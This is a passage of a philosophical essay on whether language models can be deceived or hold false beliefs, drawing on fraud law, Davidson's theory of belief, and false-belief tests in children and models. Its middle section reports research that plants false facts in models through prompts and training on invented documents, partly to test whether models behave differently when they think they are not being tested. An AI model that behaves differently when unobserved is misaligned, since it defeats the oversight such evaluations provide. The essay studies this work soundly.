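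Under section 2 of the UK's Fraud Act 2006, a person commits fraud by dishonestly making a representation that he knows is, or might be, untrue or misleading, intending to make a gain or cause a loss. Nobody has to believe him, and the gain or loss need not happen. According to the *Fraud Act 2006 Explanatory Notes*, it does not matter whether a merchant who accepts a misused card is deceived. A journal article, *The Fraud Act 2006* (2007), describes this as a change from a crime defined by its result to a crime defined by conduct. Under section 2(5), a representation may be regarded as made if someone submits it to equipment that handles communications, whether or not a person plays any part in the response. The notes give the example of entering a number into a chip-and-PIN machine. According to the notes, it would be artificial to distinguish a false statement that reaches only software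 from one that somebody posts but nobody receives.

Parliament made it possible to commit fraud by giving false information to a machine without deciding whether a machine can be deceived, and courts applying section 2 don't need to decide that either. The phrase "may be regarded as being made" describes what the offender did, not the state of the recipient, so neither side in the dispute about language models can cite the Act as authority. The older doctrine doesn't help much either, because it assumes that machines have no minds, which is part of what is in dispute.

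Civil law reached a similar position in 2007, when Renault sued a dealer called FleetPro over discounts reserved for airline pilots and their families. *Telling lies to a computer is still lying, rules High Court* (Out-Law News) reports that only three of the 217 cars FleetPro ordered went to eligible buyers. According to a passage of the judgment quoted by the blog cyb3rcrim3 (2007), no one on Renault's side had consciously evaluated the claim that an order qualified. Judge Richard Seymour accepted that lying to a claimant's machine can be deceit, provided the machine would have processed the transaction differently if given the correct information. Renault still lost, because it had made a profit on every car. The judge's condition is close to the one the House of Lords applied to merchants, but it doesn't require anyone to know anything. Because a simple database can meet it, the condition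 can help decide who should pay, but it doesn't show whether a machine believes anything false.

### False facts in the prompt

Whether language models can be deceived depends on the question that Parliament avoided. When a model repeats a falsehood that somebody has fed it, the deflationary reading is that it is only continuing the text, like the hiker who follows her guide. Researchers have a practical reason to find out whether this is right. If a model behaves well only because it has noticed that it is being tested, giving it the false belief that it is not being tested might reveal how it behaves otherwise.

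*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of giving a model a false fact: putting it in the prompt, editing the network's connections directly, and training the model further on invented documents that took the fact for granted. Most of the tests used Llama 3.3 70B, an assistant model from Meta, and 24 false facts. Some were recent events that could have happened, such as a golfer turning down a move to a rival league. Others were technical errors only an expert would notice. The most blatant contradicted basic science, such as the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance rather than the square.

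Their tests correspond roughly to the ways the deceived hiker differs from the player and the follower. They checked whether the model used the fact in tasks that didn't mention it, and whether it kept to the fact when challenged. They also used probes to check whether its hidden states for the fact resembled those for statements it had learned to be true in the ordinary way.

For the prompt condition, the researchers had another model write 20 prompts designed to be as convincing as possible and used the most effective one. This is the closest their study comes to persuading a model in conversation. The prompted model used the false facts in related tasks and in reasoning several steps removed from them. But its agreement with them dropped substantially when the researchers told it that it had been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. It also often abandoned a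 false fact when a second model argued against that fact over four turns.

A model that gives up a false claim when challenged may still have believed it. The hiker might turn back as soon as another walker contradicts the farmer, but the farmer would still have deceived her. Models also sometimes abandon right answers when a user merely contradicts them. What a model does before anyone objects is better evidence. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, put false facts in a marked place in the prompt of Qwen3-8B, a much smaller reasoning model. In one test with 80 facts, the model went along with the false fact in 30 per cent of its responses, but it did so without naming the prompt as its source in only 8 per cent. On tasks that required it to use the fact indirectly, it almost always said where the fact had come from.

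They also examined the model's hidden states with a tool called a Jacobian lens, which translates them into the words they most strongly promote. When the original model processed text that treated the false fact as true, words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" appeared much more often than with an empty prompt. This fits the deflationary reading well. The model stated the claim but attributed it to its instructions, and its hidden states promoted words such as "false", so it seems much more likely to have been playing along than to have been deceived.

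Someone who names a source is not always playing along, however. A juror who says "the witness told me the road was dry" may well believe it. This matters most for invented events dated after a model's training data ends, since the model has no earlier information to contradict them. Sutradhar and Roger found that even their specially trained models tended to attribute such claims to the prompt. They scored those responses as failures to believe, but a person who had just heard the news from somebody else might answer the same way.

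### Training on invented documents

In experiments by Slocum and colleagues, editing the network directly produced the clearest cases of parroting. It often implanted one statement or one consequence of a fact and left the rest of the model's behaviour unchanged. Training on invented documents affected behaviour much more broadly. One set of documents presented 450°F, instead of 350°F, as the normal temperature for baking cakes. Slocum and colleagues then asked the model for code to run a smart oven, safety rules for a commercial bakery and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly its ovens wear out. Across such tasks, models trained this way commonly relied on all but the most blatant false facts.

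These models also kept affirming the implanted facts when challenged, except for the least plausible ones. Telling a model that its training had included something false only slightly reduced its agreement with them, and in debates the models often tried to persuade their opponent. With six facts implanted in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning did not consistently restore the true answers. In one case the reasoning included the common advice of 350°F, but the final answer was 450°F.

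The simple deflationary reading doesn't explain these results. A request for oven software contains no false claim for the model to continue, so the network must have stored the claim and applied it to a new task. A sceptic can answer that the extra training only changed which text the model assigns high probability, and that all its output about ovens now reflects the change. This is true, but it is also true of how the model learned that water boils at 100°C, so the objection gives no reason to treat the planted falsehood differently from anything else the model has learned. It amounts to denying that models hold any claims, true or false, and experiments that compare one fact with another cannot answer it.

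Other results give a sceptic more support. A model trained on the false law of gravity applied it when solving physics problems, yet could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a passage that asserted it. That resembles a student who has learned to give the answers one particular teacher wants. Slocum and colleagues also implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and used a linear probe to look for a pattern in the hidden states that separated the false from the true. They found one for most of the false facts, but not for the most plausible ones, which were all the invented events from after the training data ends and three of the five from before it. The probe relied partly on a pattern also associated with hypothetical scenarios. The model may therefore treat some planted facts as suppositions, although Slocum and colleagues caution that the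 probe may have relied on quirks in how the invented documents were written.

An ordinary truth probe, trained on general knowledge, usually classified the planted falsehoods as true and the facts they replaced as false. But it gave similar results for models that had only received a prompt, and those models gave up the falsehood much more easily. These results are therefore not strong evidence of belief, because the probe may have detected what is true according to the text in the model's context rather than what the model would rely on elsewhere.

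Sutradhar and Roger tried to make a conveniently written prompt instil a false belief as deeply as training on documents does. They trained a single model on documents about many false facts, with each document preceded by a statement of the fact it covered, and then put new false facts in the same place in the prompt. They counted a response as showing belief only if it acted on the fact without mentioning the prompt, even in the chain of thought. On simple questions, the rate rose from 9 per cent for the original model to 65 per cent after training on 100 facts and 86 per cent after training on 10,000. When the model had to work out consequences or make estimates, it did nearly as well as models trained on one fact each, except for events dated after its training data ended. However, it abandoned the false facts more easily than those models did under pressure.

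A deflationary reading is very natural here, since the training might only have taught the model to assert whatever appears in that place and keep quiet about it. The Jacobian lens provides some evidence against this, because words such as "false" appeared about as rarely for the new false facts as for true ones. But the trained models also showed fewer of these words than the original model did for false statements elsewhere in the prompt, so training may partly have suppressed the words rather than changed what the model took to be true. The doubt is greater for a version that Sutradhar and Roger trained further by rewarding it for acting on the fact without naming its source. They warn that this may have taught the model to stay silent rather than to believe the fact, and they use "believes" to mean only that a model behaves as if it believed.

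Training on invented documents about a single false fact can evidently also disturb more in a network than that fact. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether each of 24 real and 24 fictional people, places or things was real. Models trained on documents about one false fact became worse at telling them apart, while the model trained on many facts kept most of its ability. Ordinary deception doesn't have this effect. A cook who believes a false baking temperature doesn't become worse at telling real places from fictional ones.

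Buckley's definition helps decide whether planting a fact counts as deceiving the model. Editing the model's connections directly is more like surgery than deceit, because it does not induce anything "by falsehood". Training on invented documents does work through false statements, and it works less well when they contradict what the model has already learned, much as people are harder to fool about things they know well. If a model holds the ordinary facts it has learned, it can also hold some of the plausible falsehoods researchers plant, and in that sense they have deceived it. But being deceived in this way is no more evidence that the model has the concept of a mistake than falling for the pretended throw is evidence that the dog has it.

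## Davidson's argument that believing requires the idea of a mistake

The dog that chases a ball nobody threw is a counterexample to premise 3 only if it believes that the ball is in the grass. Donald Davidson (1917–2003), an American philosopher, denied that dogs believe anything. He argued that a creature can have beliefs only if it has the concept of belief, which includes the idea that a belief may be false. If he was right, something with no idea of a mistake cannot hold a false belief, and nobody can deceive it by giving it one, because it has no beliefs at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, he was one of the most important philosophers of the later twentieth century, though his influence has since waned.

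Davidson made the argument in *Thought and Talk* (1975) and *Rational Animals* (1982). Adina Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers* (2015), reconstructs it from those essays as three claims:

- Anything that has thoughts, such as hopes, fears or intentions, has beliefs.
- Anything that has beliefs has the concept of belief.
- Anything that has the concept of belief has language.

It follows that only creatures with language can think. For Davidson, having language means being able to express many thoughts and interpret what others say, so producing the right sounds is not enough.

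Premise 3 of the popular argument requires only that believers have the concept of belief. Davidson added the claim about language, which implies that animals have no beliefs. That claim also makes language models an awkward case for him, because they produce so much language.

### The dog and the oak tree

Davidson took an example from the philosopher Norman Malcolm. A dog chases a cat towards an oak, but the cat swerves at the last moment and runs up a maple. The dog doesn't see the swerve and barks up the oak. Malcolm thought anyone watching could rightly say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak.

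Davidson asked what the dog is supposed to believe. The oak is also the oldest tree in sight, and it might be the tree the cat climbed last time. A person can believe something under one description and not another, as Lois Lane believes that Superman is a hero without believing that Clark Kent is. Nothing seems to settle which description of the oak the dog has in mind. It isn't even clear that the dog can think of the oak as a tree, since that would require many other beliefs, such as that trees grow, need water and have leaves. Nobody needs all of these beliefs, but someone with none of them would not be thinking about trees.

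Davidson admitted that these considerations do not prove thought requires language. Roskies points out that even if beliefs and sentences both have definite contents, it doesn't follow that only sentences can supply them. Jerry Fodor, for instance, held that creatures think in an inner language, which they might have without being able to speak.

Ludwig (2011), in *Triangulation Triangulated*, compares describing a dog's beliefs to measuring temperature. Celsius and Fahrenheit give different numbers for the same temperature, and neither is wrong. Several English sentences may likewise fit the dog's state equally well because English draws finer distinctions than the dog does. If so, the dog could still have a belief about where the cat went. To deny that the dog has one, Davidson needs his claim that every believer has the concept of belief.

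### The coin in the pocket

Suppose a woman believes there is a coin in her pocket. She empties the pocket, finds no coin and is surprised. Davidson distinguished her surprise from two simpler reactions. A loud bang might startle her even if she had no beliefs about it. She might also stop believing the coin was there without being surprised. To be surprised, she must be aware of a contrast between what she believed before and what she believes now, and realise that her earlier belief was false. This realisation is a belief about a belief, so it requires the concept of belief.

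This shows only that surprise requires the concept. To show that belief requires it too, Davidson had to claim that every believer is capable of surprise. A creature needs a large stock of beliefs to have any at all, and he thought nobody could have such a stock without sometimes being surprised to find that a belief was wrong. On his view, a thinker must have the concept available but need not constantly monitor their beliefs, since most thinking is unselfconscious.

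Davidson gives little argument for the claim that every believer is capable of surprise, although premise 3 rests on it. A creature that responds to evidence will stop expecting a coin when it finds that the pocket is empty. Recognising that the earlier belief was false is a further step, as Davidson insisted. The dog that stops searching the grass and inspects its owner's hand seems to change its mind without taking that step.

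The philosopher Donald Weiss posed a harder case for Davidson by imagining Arthur, a kind of superdog from another planet who hatches on Earth and grows up alone, without language, while people watch through one-way mirrors. One day Arthur heats a piece of metal and tries to hammer it flat, but it won't give. He tries again more carefully, then sits motionless for fifteen minutes. Suddenly he leaps up, builds a much bigger fire and succeeds. Weiss took this as strong evidence that Arthur had reflected on his own beliefs. Davidson agreed that if Arthur was surprised, he had both beliefs and reflective thoughts, but objected that Weiss had described the scene in a way that assumed what Weiss was trying to show. Davidson thought conversation would give clearer evidence that a creature understands the difference between what it believes and what is the case.

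### Why Davidson thought it takes two

Davidson argues that anyone who has the concept of belief also has the concept of objective truth, because a belief is a state that is true or false depending on how things are. Conversation shows that people have this concept. Two people who disagree about whether there is a coin in a pocket must have the same claim in mind, and must take its truth to depend on what is in the pocket rather than on what either of them thinks. Davidson also needed to show that a creature could not get the concept without conversation. He admitted that he did not know how to show this and offered an analogy instead.

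Davidson thought that a creature on its own is like a surveyor who cannot move. The surveyor can tell the direction of a tree but not its distance. To calculate the distance, she needs to sight the tree from a second spot and know the length of the baseline, the line between the two spots. Similarly, a lone creature can respond successfully to objects, but with only one point of view it cannot make sense of a difference between how things seem and how they are. A second creature that responds to the same object supplies another point of view, and language connects the two as the baseline connects the surveyor's two spots. Davidson called this arrangement triangulation.

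James (2016), in *Triangulation, the Third Dogma, and the Problem of Objectivity*, breaks the process into steps. Two creatures find the same objects similar and respond to them in similar ways. Each learns to recognise the other's responses and connect them with the objects, and each responds to what the other does. Their responses usually agree. But suppose both normally react to rabbits, and one day a tree hides a rabbit from one of them, so only the other reacts. The mismatch gives each creature a check on its own responses. A solitary creature could not have this check, because whatever seems similar to it counts as similar for it.

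According to James, Davidson thinks triangulation is not enough to give a creature the idea of a mistake. Animals in a troop can triangulate on a predator without having that idea. A creature acquires it only when it can interpret what another creature says about the object they are both responding to.

Ludwig explains why interpretation calls for the idea of error. Someone might learn the language of a stranger, Karla, by noting which sentences she accepts and when. The learner has to assume that Karla is mostly right about what is in front of her, since otherwise there would be no way to connect her words with things, and that her beliefs mostly fit together. These assumptions can conflict. Suppose Karla points to a distant cow and uses what seems to be her word for "horse", having already said that no animal of that kind has horns. If her word covers cows as well, she is right about the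 distant animal but her beliefs conflict. It makes more sense to suppose that she has mistaken a cow for a horse. An interpreter therefore has regular use for the idea of a mistake, but this doesn't show that only interpreters can have it.

### Could one creature be enough?

Someone might discover her own mistake without anyone else's help. In Ludwig's example, a walker sees what she takes to be a man on a hillside. Two minutes later, from closer up, she sees only a small withered tree. She knows that men don't turn into trees, so she cannot consistently keep all her beliefs, and the obvious one to give up is that a man was there. She has seen the same place from two points of view, and the idea of a false belief helps her make sense of the difference. Davidson's analogy seems to suggest this possibility, since one surveyor can take both measurements by walking between the two spots.

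A defender of Davidson could reply that the second look is another of the walker's own responses, which may replace the first but isn't an independent check on it. Ludwig accepts that changing her beliefs in this way doesn't by itself require the concept of belief. He argues that if she has the concept, she can apply it without talking to anyone.

The reply also raises a difficulty for Davidson's own account. To a creature with no idea of error, another animal's failure to react to the rabbit may be just one more event. Roskies argues that I can treat another creature as having a separate view of the world only if I already take that creature to be part of the world outside my mind. If so, triangulation cannot explain how I first came to distinguish the world from my own view of it. She also sees no reason why the interaction must involve speech, since acting together might work as well.

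Davidson could answer that he never meant these abilities to arrive one after the other. He held that three kinds of knowledge depend on one another: knowledge of one's own mind, of other minds and of the world. A child acquires them gradually, as adults respond to the child's sounds in the presence of things they can both see. This reduces the threat of circularity. But even if children acquire all three together, a solitary creature might still acquire the idea of error some other way.

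Another worry is that two people can agree and both be wrong, so agreement cannot make a claim true. Davidson accepted this. He thought other people matter for objectivity because communicating with them depends on interacting with the same world.

Davidson also used triangulation to explain what a thought is about, which is the problem in the frog and pellet example. When someone sees a cow and thinks "cow", the causes of the thought include the cow, the light from it, the stimulation of the eyes and the cow's ancestors. Davidson proposed that the thought is about the cause that two communicating creatures share, at the point where the causal chains leading to each of them meet.

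Ludwig objects that two creatures reacting together will always share more than one cause. If two people watching the news exclaim at the same moment, the causes of both exclamations include the picture on the screen, the broadcast signal, the studio and the events in the report. We could choose the cause that people naturally notice, but that relies on facts about human minds, and Davidson wanted to work out what creatures think from facts that don't presuppose anything about minds. On James's reading, Davidson never expected causes alone to pick out the object of a thought. Triangulation without language only makes objects available, and the creatures' thoughts come to be about those objects once the creatures can talk about them.

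### Roskies's three readings

Roskies argues that Davidson's argument depends on an ambiguity in the phrase "concept of belief". She distinguishes robust, deflationary and intermediate readings of the phrase, and finds that the argument fails on each.

On the robust reading, having the concept means being able to pass a false-belief task, which involves attributing to someone a picture of the world that may differ from how the world is and recognising the circumstances that would produce it. The standard findings are that children cannot do this until about the age of four. Yet two- and three-year-olds say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", and it is hard to deny that they have beliefs. Davidson assumes both that having beliefs requires the concept and that the concept requires language. If the standard findings are right, the first premise is false on this reading, because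 some believers lack the robust concept. If infants already grasp false beliefs, as some psychologists think, the second is false.

On the deflationary reading, having the concept of belief requires only understanding that the world can differ from how one takes it to be. Roskies thinks this is closest to what Davidson meant, because he linked the concept of belief to objective truth and treated surprise as a sign of having that concept. But she thinks infants and animals show that having the concept in this sense doesn't require language.

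Roskies's main example is a 1992 study by the psychologist Karen Wynn. Five-month-old infants saw an experimenter put a toy behind a screen and then add a second toy. When the experimenter lowered the screen, there were either two toys or one. The infants looked longer when there was only one. Studies of simple addition and subtraction with other numbers up to three gave similar results. Roskies infers that the infants had represented what was behind the screen, registered that it didn't match what they saw, and given priority to what they saw. She takes this to be, in essence, recognising that beliefs can fail to match reality. Infants show this effect more than a year before they have language. Other primates, which never learn to speak, also look longer at unexpected results. This counts against a reply Davidson might have made, that infants at least have an undeveloped capacity for language.

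The intermediate reading requires the ability to attribute mental states to oneself or others, though not the full ability that false-belief tasks test. If recognising what others can see is enough, some animals have the concept without language. In an experiment by Brian Hare and colleagues, low-ranking chimpanzees in the presence of a dominant one approached food only when the dominant one could not see the food. A more demanding version requires attributing states that function as beliefs in explaining what others do. Roskies grants that there is no compelling evidence of this ability in other animals, and that it may require language. Some results with 15-month-olds suggest that it does not, but she regards this evidence as the least well established. She mainly objects that Davidson gives no reason why a creature would need this ability to have beliefs. It seems that a creature must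 have beliefs before it can have beliefs about them.

Davidson would probably have rejected the idea of an intermediate concept. *Awareness of Belief* gives the example of Tom, who thinks it isn't raining and knows that Molly thinks it is. Some philosophers would say that Tom could be aware of both beliefs without understanding that one must be false. Davidson held that being aware of a belief includes understanding that it might be false.

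Roskies concludes that the argument seems convincing only because the meaning of "concept of belief" shifts. Every believer plausibly has the concept in the deflationary sense, and the robust concept plausibly requires language. But these are different concepts, so the two claims together don't show that believing requires language.

The weakest part of Roskies's case is the evidence from looking times. A burglar alarm also detects a mismatch between the window's present state and the state it was set for, and it gives priority to the signal from the window, but it isn't aware of having been wrong. Infants' expectations are surely richer than the alarm's settings, but longer looking alone doesn't show that an infant regards its earlier expectation as false. The infant may simply have changed its mind, which Davidson distinguished from surprise. Roskies herself mentions unpublished results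 from the psychologist Susan Carey that called into question how researchers interpret some of the evidence for animal and infant belief.

Someone defending Davidson can therefore deny that the infants were surprised in his sense. But the more surprise requires, the harder it is to see why every believer must be capable of it. A three-year-old who looks under the bed for a ball and then tries the cupboard appears to have had a false belief, whether or not she realises that it was false. Davidson's argument needs a concept that every believer must have and that no infant or dog has. He doesn't show that there is such a concept, and without one premise 3 loses its main philosophical support.

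### Surprise and surprisal

Researchers who study language models define the "surprisal" of a token as −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. This is quite different from surprise. A token with a probability of 0.5 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 0.001 has a surprisal of about 10 bits. The pre-training loss is the average surprisal of the tokens that actually came next, usually calculated with natural logarithms instead of base 2.

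Surprisal measures how improbable a token was, regardless of whether it makes a sentence false. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.001 to "Berlin" after "The capital of France is", and the same probability to "alpaca" after "My neighbour keeps a pet". Both words have a surprisal of about 10 bits, even though "Berlin" makes the first sentence false and the second sentence may be true.

Calculating surprisal doesn't require beliefs either. A simple program that counts how often one word follows another can do it. And an unlikely token doesn't prove that the prediction was mistaken, since events with a probability of 0.001 should happen about one time in a thousand. When such a token appears, a language model computes a new distribution from the longer text, and it doesn't have to represent the earlier distribution as wrong to do this. It might still do so, but we would have to examine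 its hidden states or its later behaviour to find out.

This comparison makes the deflationary concept seem to require very little. If a creature has it as soon as it revises an expectation in light of conflicting information, a model processing an unlikely word comes close to having it too. Roskies does not discuss language models, and she could say that infants do something richer, but looking times alone would not show what that is. If nothing richer is necessary, even a base model may have a minimal concept of objective reality, contrary to premise 2.

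### What Davidson's view implies about models

In *Turing's Test* (1990), Davidson considers Alan Turing's proposal to judge a computer by whether someone exchanging typed messages with it can tell it from a person. He writes that if a friend turned out to be made of silicon, he would still consider the friend a person and would change his mind about what people could be made of. He also allows that fluent, appropriate answers would be good evidence that knowledge of English and of the world had produced them.

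But Davidson thought the knowledge might belong to a programmer, who could understand how words relate to things and give the computer only rules that relate words to other words. The sentences on the screen would have a meaning, but the computer would not mean anything by them. To find out whether it meant anything, the questioner would have to watch it respond to objects that both of them could observe.

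Davidson argued that meaning requires the right history, so watching a system's present behaviour might not be enough to tell what it means by its words. A computer with a sensor could produce "That's a dog" whenever a dog was near, without having learned anything from dogs. Davidson imagined a speaker who has met only "cogs", non-dogs that look exactly like dogs, and calls them "dogs". That speaker's word means cogs, and he makes a mistake when he applies it to a real dog.

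In *Representation and Interpretation* (1990), Davidson denied that an exact physical copy of himself would have thoughts if lightning had just created it from a rotten log. The copy would seem to recognise his friends, but it would have no history of interacting with them or with anything else. He left open the possibility of thinking machines, provided they could learn from causal interactions with the world and had already done so.

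Applying these conditions to language models goes beyond what Davidson wrote. He would probably have denied that a base model trained only on text has beliefs. It has learned how words relate to other words, while the people who wrote the text supplied the connections with things, much as the programmer did in Davidson's example. Such a model can continue a conversation about a coin in a pocket, but it has no view of the pocket to compare with the user's. Shanahan also stresses the shared world, but he focuses on how beliefs are updated on evidence rather than how a thinker acquires the concept of error.

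However, Davidson's doubts about Malcolm's dog hardly apply to a capable assistant model. It can distinguish "the cat went up the oak" from "the cat went up the oldest tree in sight", and it can produce many sensible sentences about what trees are like. It can also disagree with a user and respond to corrections, so people can interpret its output much as they interpret each other's.

Davidson's requirement about history also leaves some room for language models to have thoughts. He said that nobody can have a thought about squid unless it "somehow traces back causally to appropriate samples". A model's use of the word "squid" does trace back to squid, through the people who saw them and wrote about them. People also learn about many things only from reading. But Davidson thought their language ultimately depends on simpler cases in which they learned words in the presence of things they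 could perceive. A model trained only on text has no such cases.

The question is harder for a model that can process images. Suppose a user shows it a bird through a phone's camera, the model outputs "cormorant", and the user replies that the bird is a shag. The user and the model are now responding to the same bird and to each other, as triangulation requires. If the developers trained the model on pictures, it also has some history of causal contact with birds. But if the conversation does not change the model's weights, the model will keep the correction only while it remains in context. A robot that had learned from months of people's corrections would be a better candidate for having beliefs. Davidson did not say exactly how much history is enough, or how closely a machine must resemble a person, and he thought it made most sense to treat thoughtfulness as a matter of degree. His view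 therefore does not clearly settle whether many current systems have beliefs.

Davidson's argument therefore supports premise 3 of the popular argument but does not establish premise 2. To show that models lack the concept of a mistake, a defender would still have to show that they lack the interaction, the history or the ability to interpret others that Davidson required. He also thought that a creature has both beliefs and the concept of a mistake, or neither. Anyone who accepts his argument and concludes, perhaps from the experiments with planted facts, that models have false beliefs must therefore accept that models have the concept of a mistake. Someone who rejects his argument can accept that models have false beliefs and still doubt that they have the concept.

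## Tests of telling belief from fact, in people and in models

Someone who rejects Davidson's argument needs another way to find out whether a creature has the concept of a mistake. Psychologists who study small children have the same problem, and they usually set up a situation in which someone has a false belief. If a girl thinks her coat is in the hall, and it is, a child who predicts that she will look there may be thinking about her belief or only about the coat. But if her brother has moved the coat to the kitchen without telling her, a child who thinks only about the coat will wrongly predict that she will look in the kitchen.

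### Where Maxi looks for his chocolate

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner used this idea in 1983. They told children about a boy called Maxi, who puts some chocolate in a blue cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to a green cupboard. Maxi comes back wanting chocolate, and the experimenter asks where he will look. The right answer is the blue cupboard. The experimenter also checks that the child remembers the story and knows where the chocolate really is.

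None of the children aged three to four pointed to the right place in both stories. Among those aged four to six, 57 per cent did, and among those aged six to nine, 86 per cent. The children who failed mostly pointed to where the chocolate was, as if Maxi must know what they knew, rather than guessing. Many later studies use the Sally-Anne test, a similar story about two dolls. Roskies used "having the robust concept of belief" to mean passing such a test.

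### A child's own mistake

In 1988, Alison Gopnik and Janet Astington asked children about their own mistakes rather than someone else's, such as Maxi's, using the unexpected-contents task. The experimenter shows a child a tube of Smarties, a brand of sweets, and asks what is in it. The child says Smarties. The experimenter opens the tube to reveal pencils, closes it again and asks what the child thought was inside before they opened it. Most three-year-olds answer "pencils". By age five, most children correctly answer "Smarties".

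The three-year-old has made a mistake, discovered it and, within a minute, denied making it. Poor memory doesn't explain this well. Gopnik and Astington also showed children a toy house, replaced the object inside with another, and asked what had been there at first. Three-year-olds mostly answered correctly, so they could remember how things had been even though they couldn't recall what they had believed.

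This is the most direct standard test of whether someone has the concept of their own mistake. It also counts against premise 3, since the child plainly took the tube to contain sweets but couldn't report having been wrong. A defender of the premise could attribute this failure to the wording of the question, or to the influence of what the child now knows. Henry Wellman, David Cross and Julanne Watson examined such explanations in a 2001 meta-analysis of 178 studies. Children of two and a half were wrong more than 80 per cent of the time. They reached 50 per cent correct at about three years and eight months, and kept improving after that. Their results did not differ reliably between questions about their own beliefs and questions about another person's. Some changes made the tasks easier, such as telling the child that one character was tricking the other, but children still improved with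 age.

### The evidence from infants

In 2005 Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported that 15-month-olds already expect people to act on false beliefs. The infants watched a woman hide a toy in one of two boxes. The toy moved to the other box while she couldn't see. The infants looked longer when she reached into the box that now held the toy, which suggests that they expected her to reach into the empty one. Critics replied that the infants might have learned only that people look for things where they last saw them.

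Since then, several attempts to reproduce related findings have failed. In 2018 Louisa Kulke and colleagues repeated four well-known tasks that record where adults look in anticipation of someone's next move. Only one reliably gave the original result, and it stopped doing so once they removed some flaws in the design. In 2021 a team working in two laboratories could not reproduce a much-cited 2007 result with two-year-olds. The team included Victoria Southgate, who had led the original study. ManyBabies, a collaboration of infant laboratories, chose to start by testing something simpler, whether toddlers look differently when someone knows where an object is than when the person doesn't. Even if they clearly do, that would not show that they understand false beliefs. The infant studies are therefore too uncertain at present to support Roskies much, or to answer the objection that three-year-olds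 pose to Davidson.

### Adult signers in Nicaragua

Deaf children whose hearing parents don't sign usually pass false-belief tasks much later than those whose parents do. This suggests that language matters, but the children who pass late also miss years of ordinary conversation about other things. An unusual episode in Nicaragua let researchers study adults.

Until the late 1970s, most deaf Nicaraguans had no sign language in common. New schools then brought deaf children together, and the children began to create one. Later pupils enriched it, so younger signers soon had a fuller language than older ones. In *Language Promotes False-Belief Understanding*, Pyers and Senghas (2009) followed adult and adolescent signers over two years. They recorded how often the signers used signs for mental states and how well they did on a false-belief task that required very little language. In one of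 the task's picture stories, as described by Scientific American, two boys put a toy under a bed, one leaves, and the other moves the toy. The signer then had to complete the story.

The adults who had learned the early form of the language as children produced few signs for thinking or knowing, and did poorly on the task. Two years later, some of them had learned more of these signs and did better. Social experience was evidently not enough to pass the task, because these adults had far more of it than any five-year-old. But the groups were small, and the result doesn't show whether the new signs gave the adults the concept of a false belief or made it easier to apply a concept they already had.

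Some other Nicaraguans, who began signing after the age of ten, did worse than early learners on a false-belief task but still used expressions for mental states when they retold a cartoon. *False belief understanding requires language experience, but its precursor abilities do not* (Gagne, Goico and colleagues, 2018) discusses adult homesigners, deaf people who communicate through their own gestures and have had little or no contact with an established language. These adults can work out what another person sees, and they succeed on representational-change tasks, which include Gopnik and Astington's question about the tube, but they show limited understanding of other people's false beliefs. If these findings hold, recognising that one's own view has changed may take less language than predicting what a mistaken person will do.

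None of this suggests that the older signers were hard to fool. A person who didn't see a toy move will look for it in the wrong place, whether or not she can predict that someone else would make the same mistake. The older signers are a better example for premise 3 than the dog, because hardly anyone would deny that adults have beliefs.

### Following beliefs without the idea of falsehood

Passing a false-belief task might not require understanding that beliefs can be false. In *Awareness of Belief*, the philosopher Stephen Butterfill distinguishes appreciating that other people's beliefs can differ from one's own (the Variation Requirement) from understanding what it is for a belief to be false (the Truth Requirement). He thinks somebody could meet the Variation Requirement without meeting the Truth Requirement, which Davidson thought was impossible.

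Butterfill compares beliefs with maps. A traveller could use maps well, and discard any that kept getting her lost, without knowing why maps work or even that they represent towns. She would know only that following a map gets people where they want to go. Butterfill calls someone who treats beliefs this way a mindreader. She knows how people come by their beliefs and what they will do as a result. An interpreter also knows why a belief *should* lead to a particular action, and on his view only the interpreter uses the idea of truth. For example, if Molly wants to stay dry, she ought to take an umbrella because she believes that it will keep her dry.

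A pragmatist about truth, such as William James, would object that a true belief is one that guides people to successful action. If so, the mindreader already understands truth. Butterfill accepts that his conclusion depends on rejecting this view.

If he is right, a child could predict that Maxi will look in the blue cupboard just from knowing that people go back to where they left things. The question about the tube of pencils comes closer to testing the Truth Requirement, but a child might recall having thought "sweets" without judging that the thought was incorrect. In a stricter test, the child would have to say whether Maxi is right and what he should conclude when he finds the cupboard empty. Every test of this kind on language models has the same limitation, since a correct prediction doesn't establish understanding.

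### From GPT-3 to reasoning models

The Nicaraguan findings raise the possibility that exposure to language is enough to teach someone about false beliefs. Language models provide a way to test this, since a model trained on text learns only from language. For *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022) wrote 12 new stories modelled on Maxi's. In one, Sean puts a book in a box and leaves, and Anna moves it to a basket. The researchers gave a version of GPT-3 the story followed by "Sean thinks the book is in the" and compared the probabilities of "box" and "basket". In matching stories, Sean watched Anna move the book. GPT-3 gave the correct word the higher probability 74.5 per cent of the time, while people were right 82.7 per cent of the time. The human figure includes only participants who passed attention checks, a little over half of the 1,156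 recruits.

The wording also influenced GPT-3. It leaned towards the box when the sentence was about where Sean "thinks" the book is, and towards the basket when it was about where he "goes to get" the book. This may be because writers say that somebody "thinks" something mainly when they doubt it themselves. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), which used the same stories with 41 open-weight models, reports that "thinks" biases people in the same direction.

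GPT-3's results are out of date. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, gave Sally-Anne stories to GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini. Every model correctly predicted where a mistaken character would look every time. On questions about what one character thinks another believes, only Grok-3-mini made an error, giving one wrong answer.

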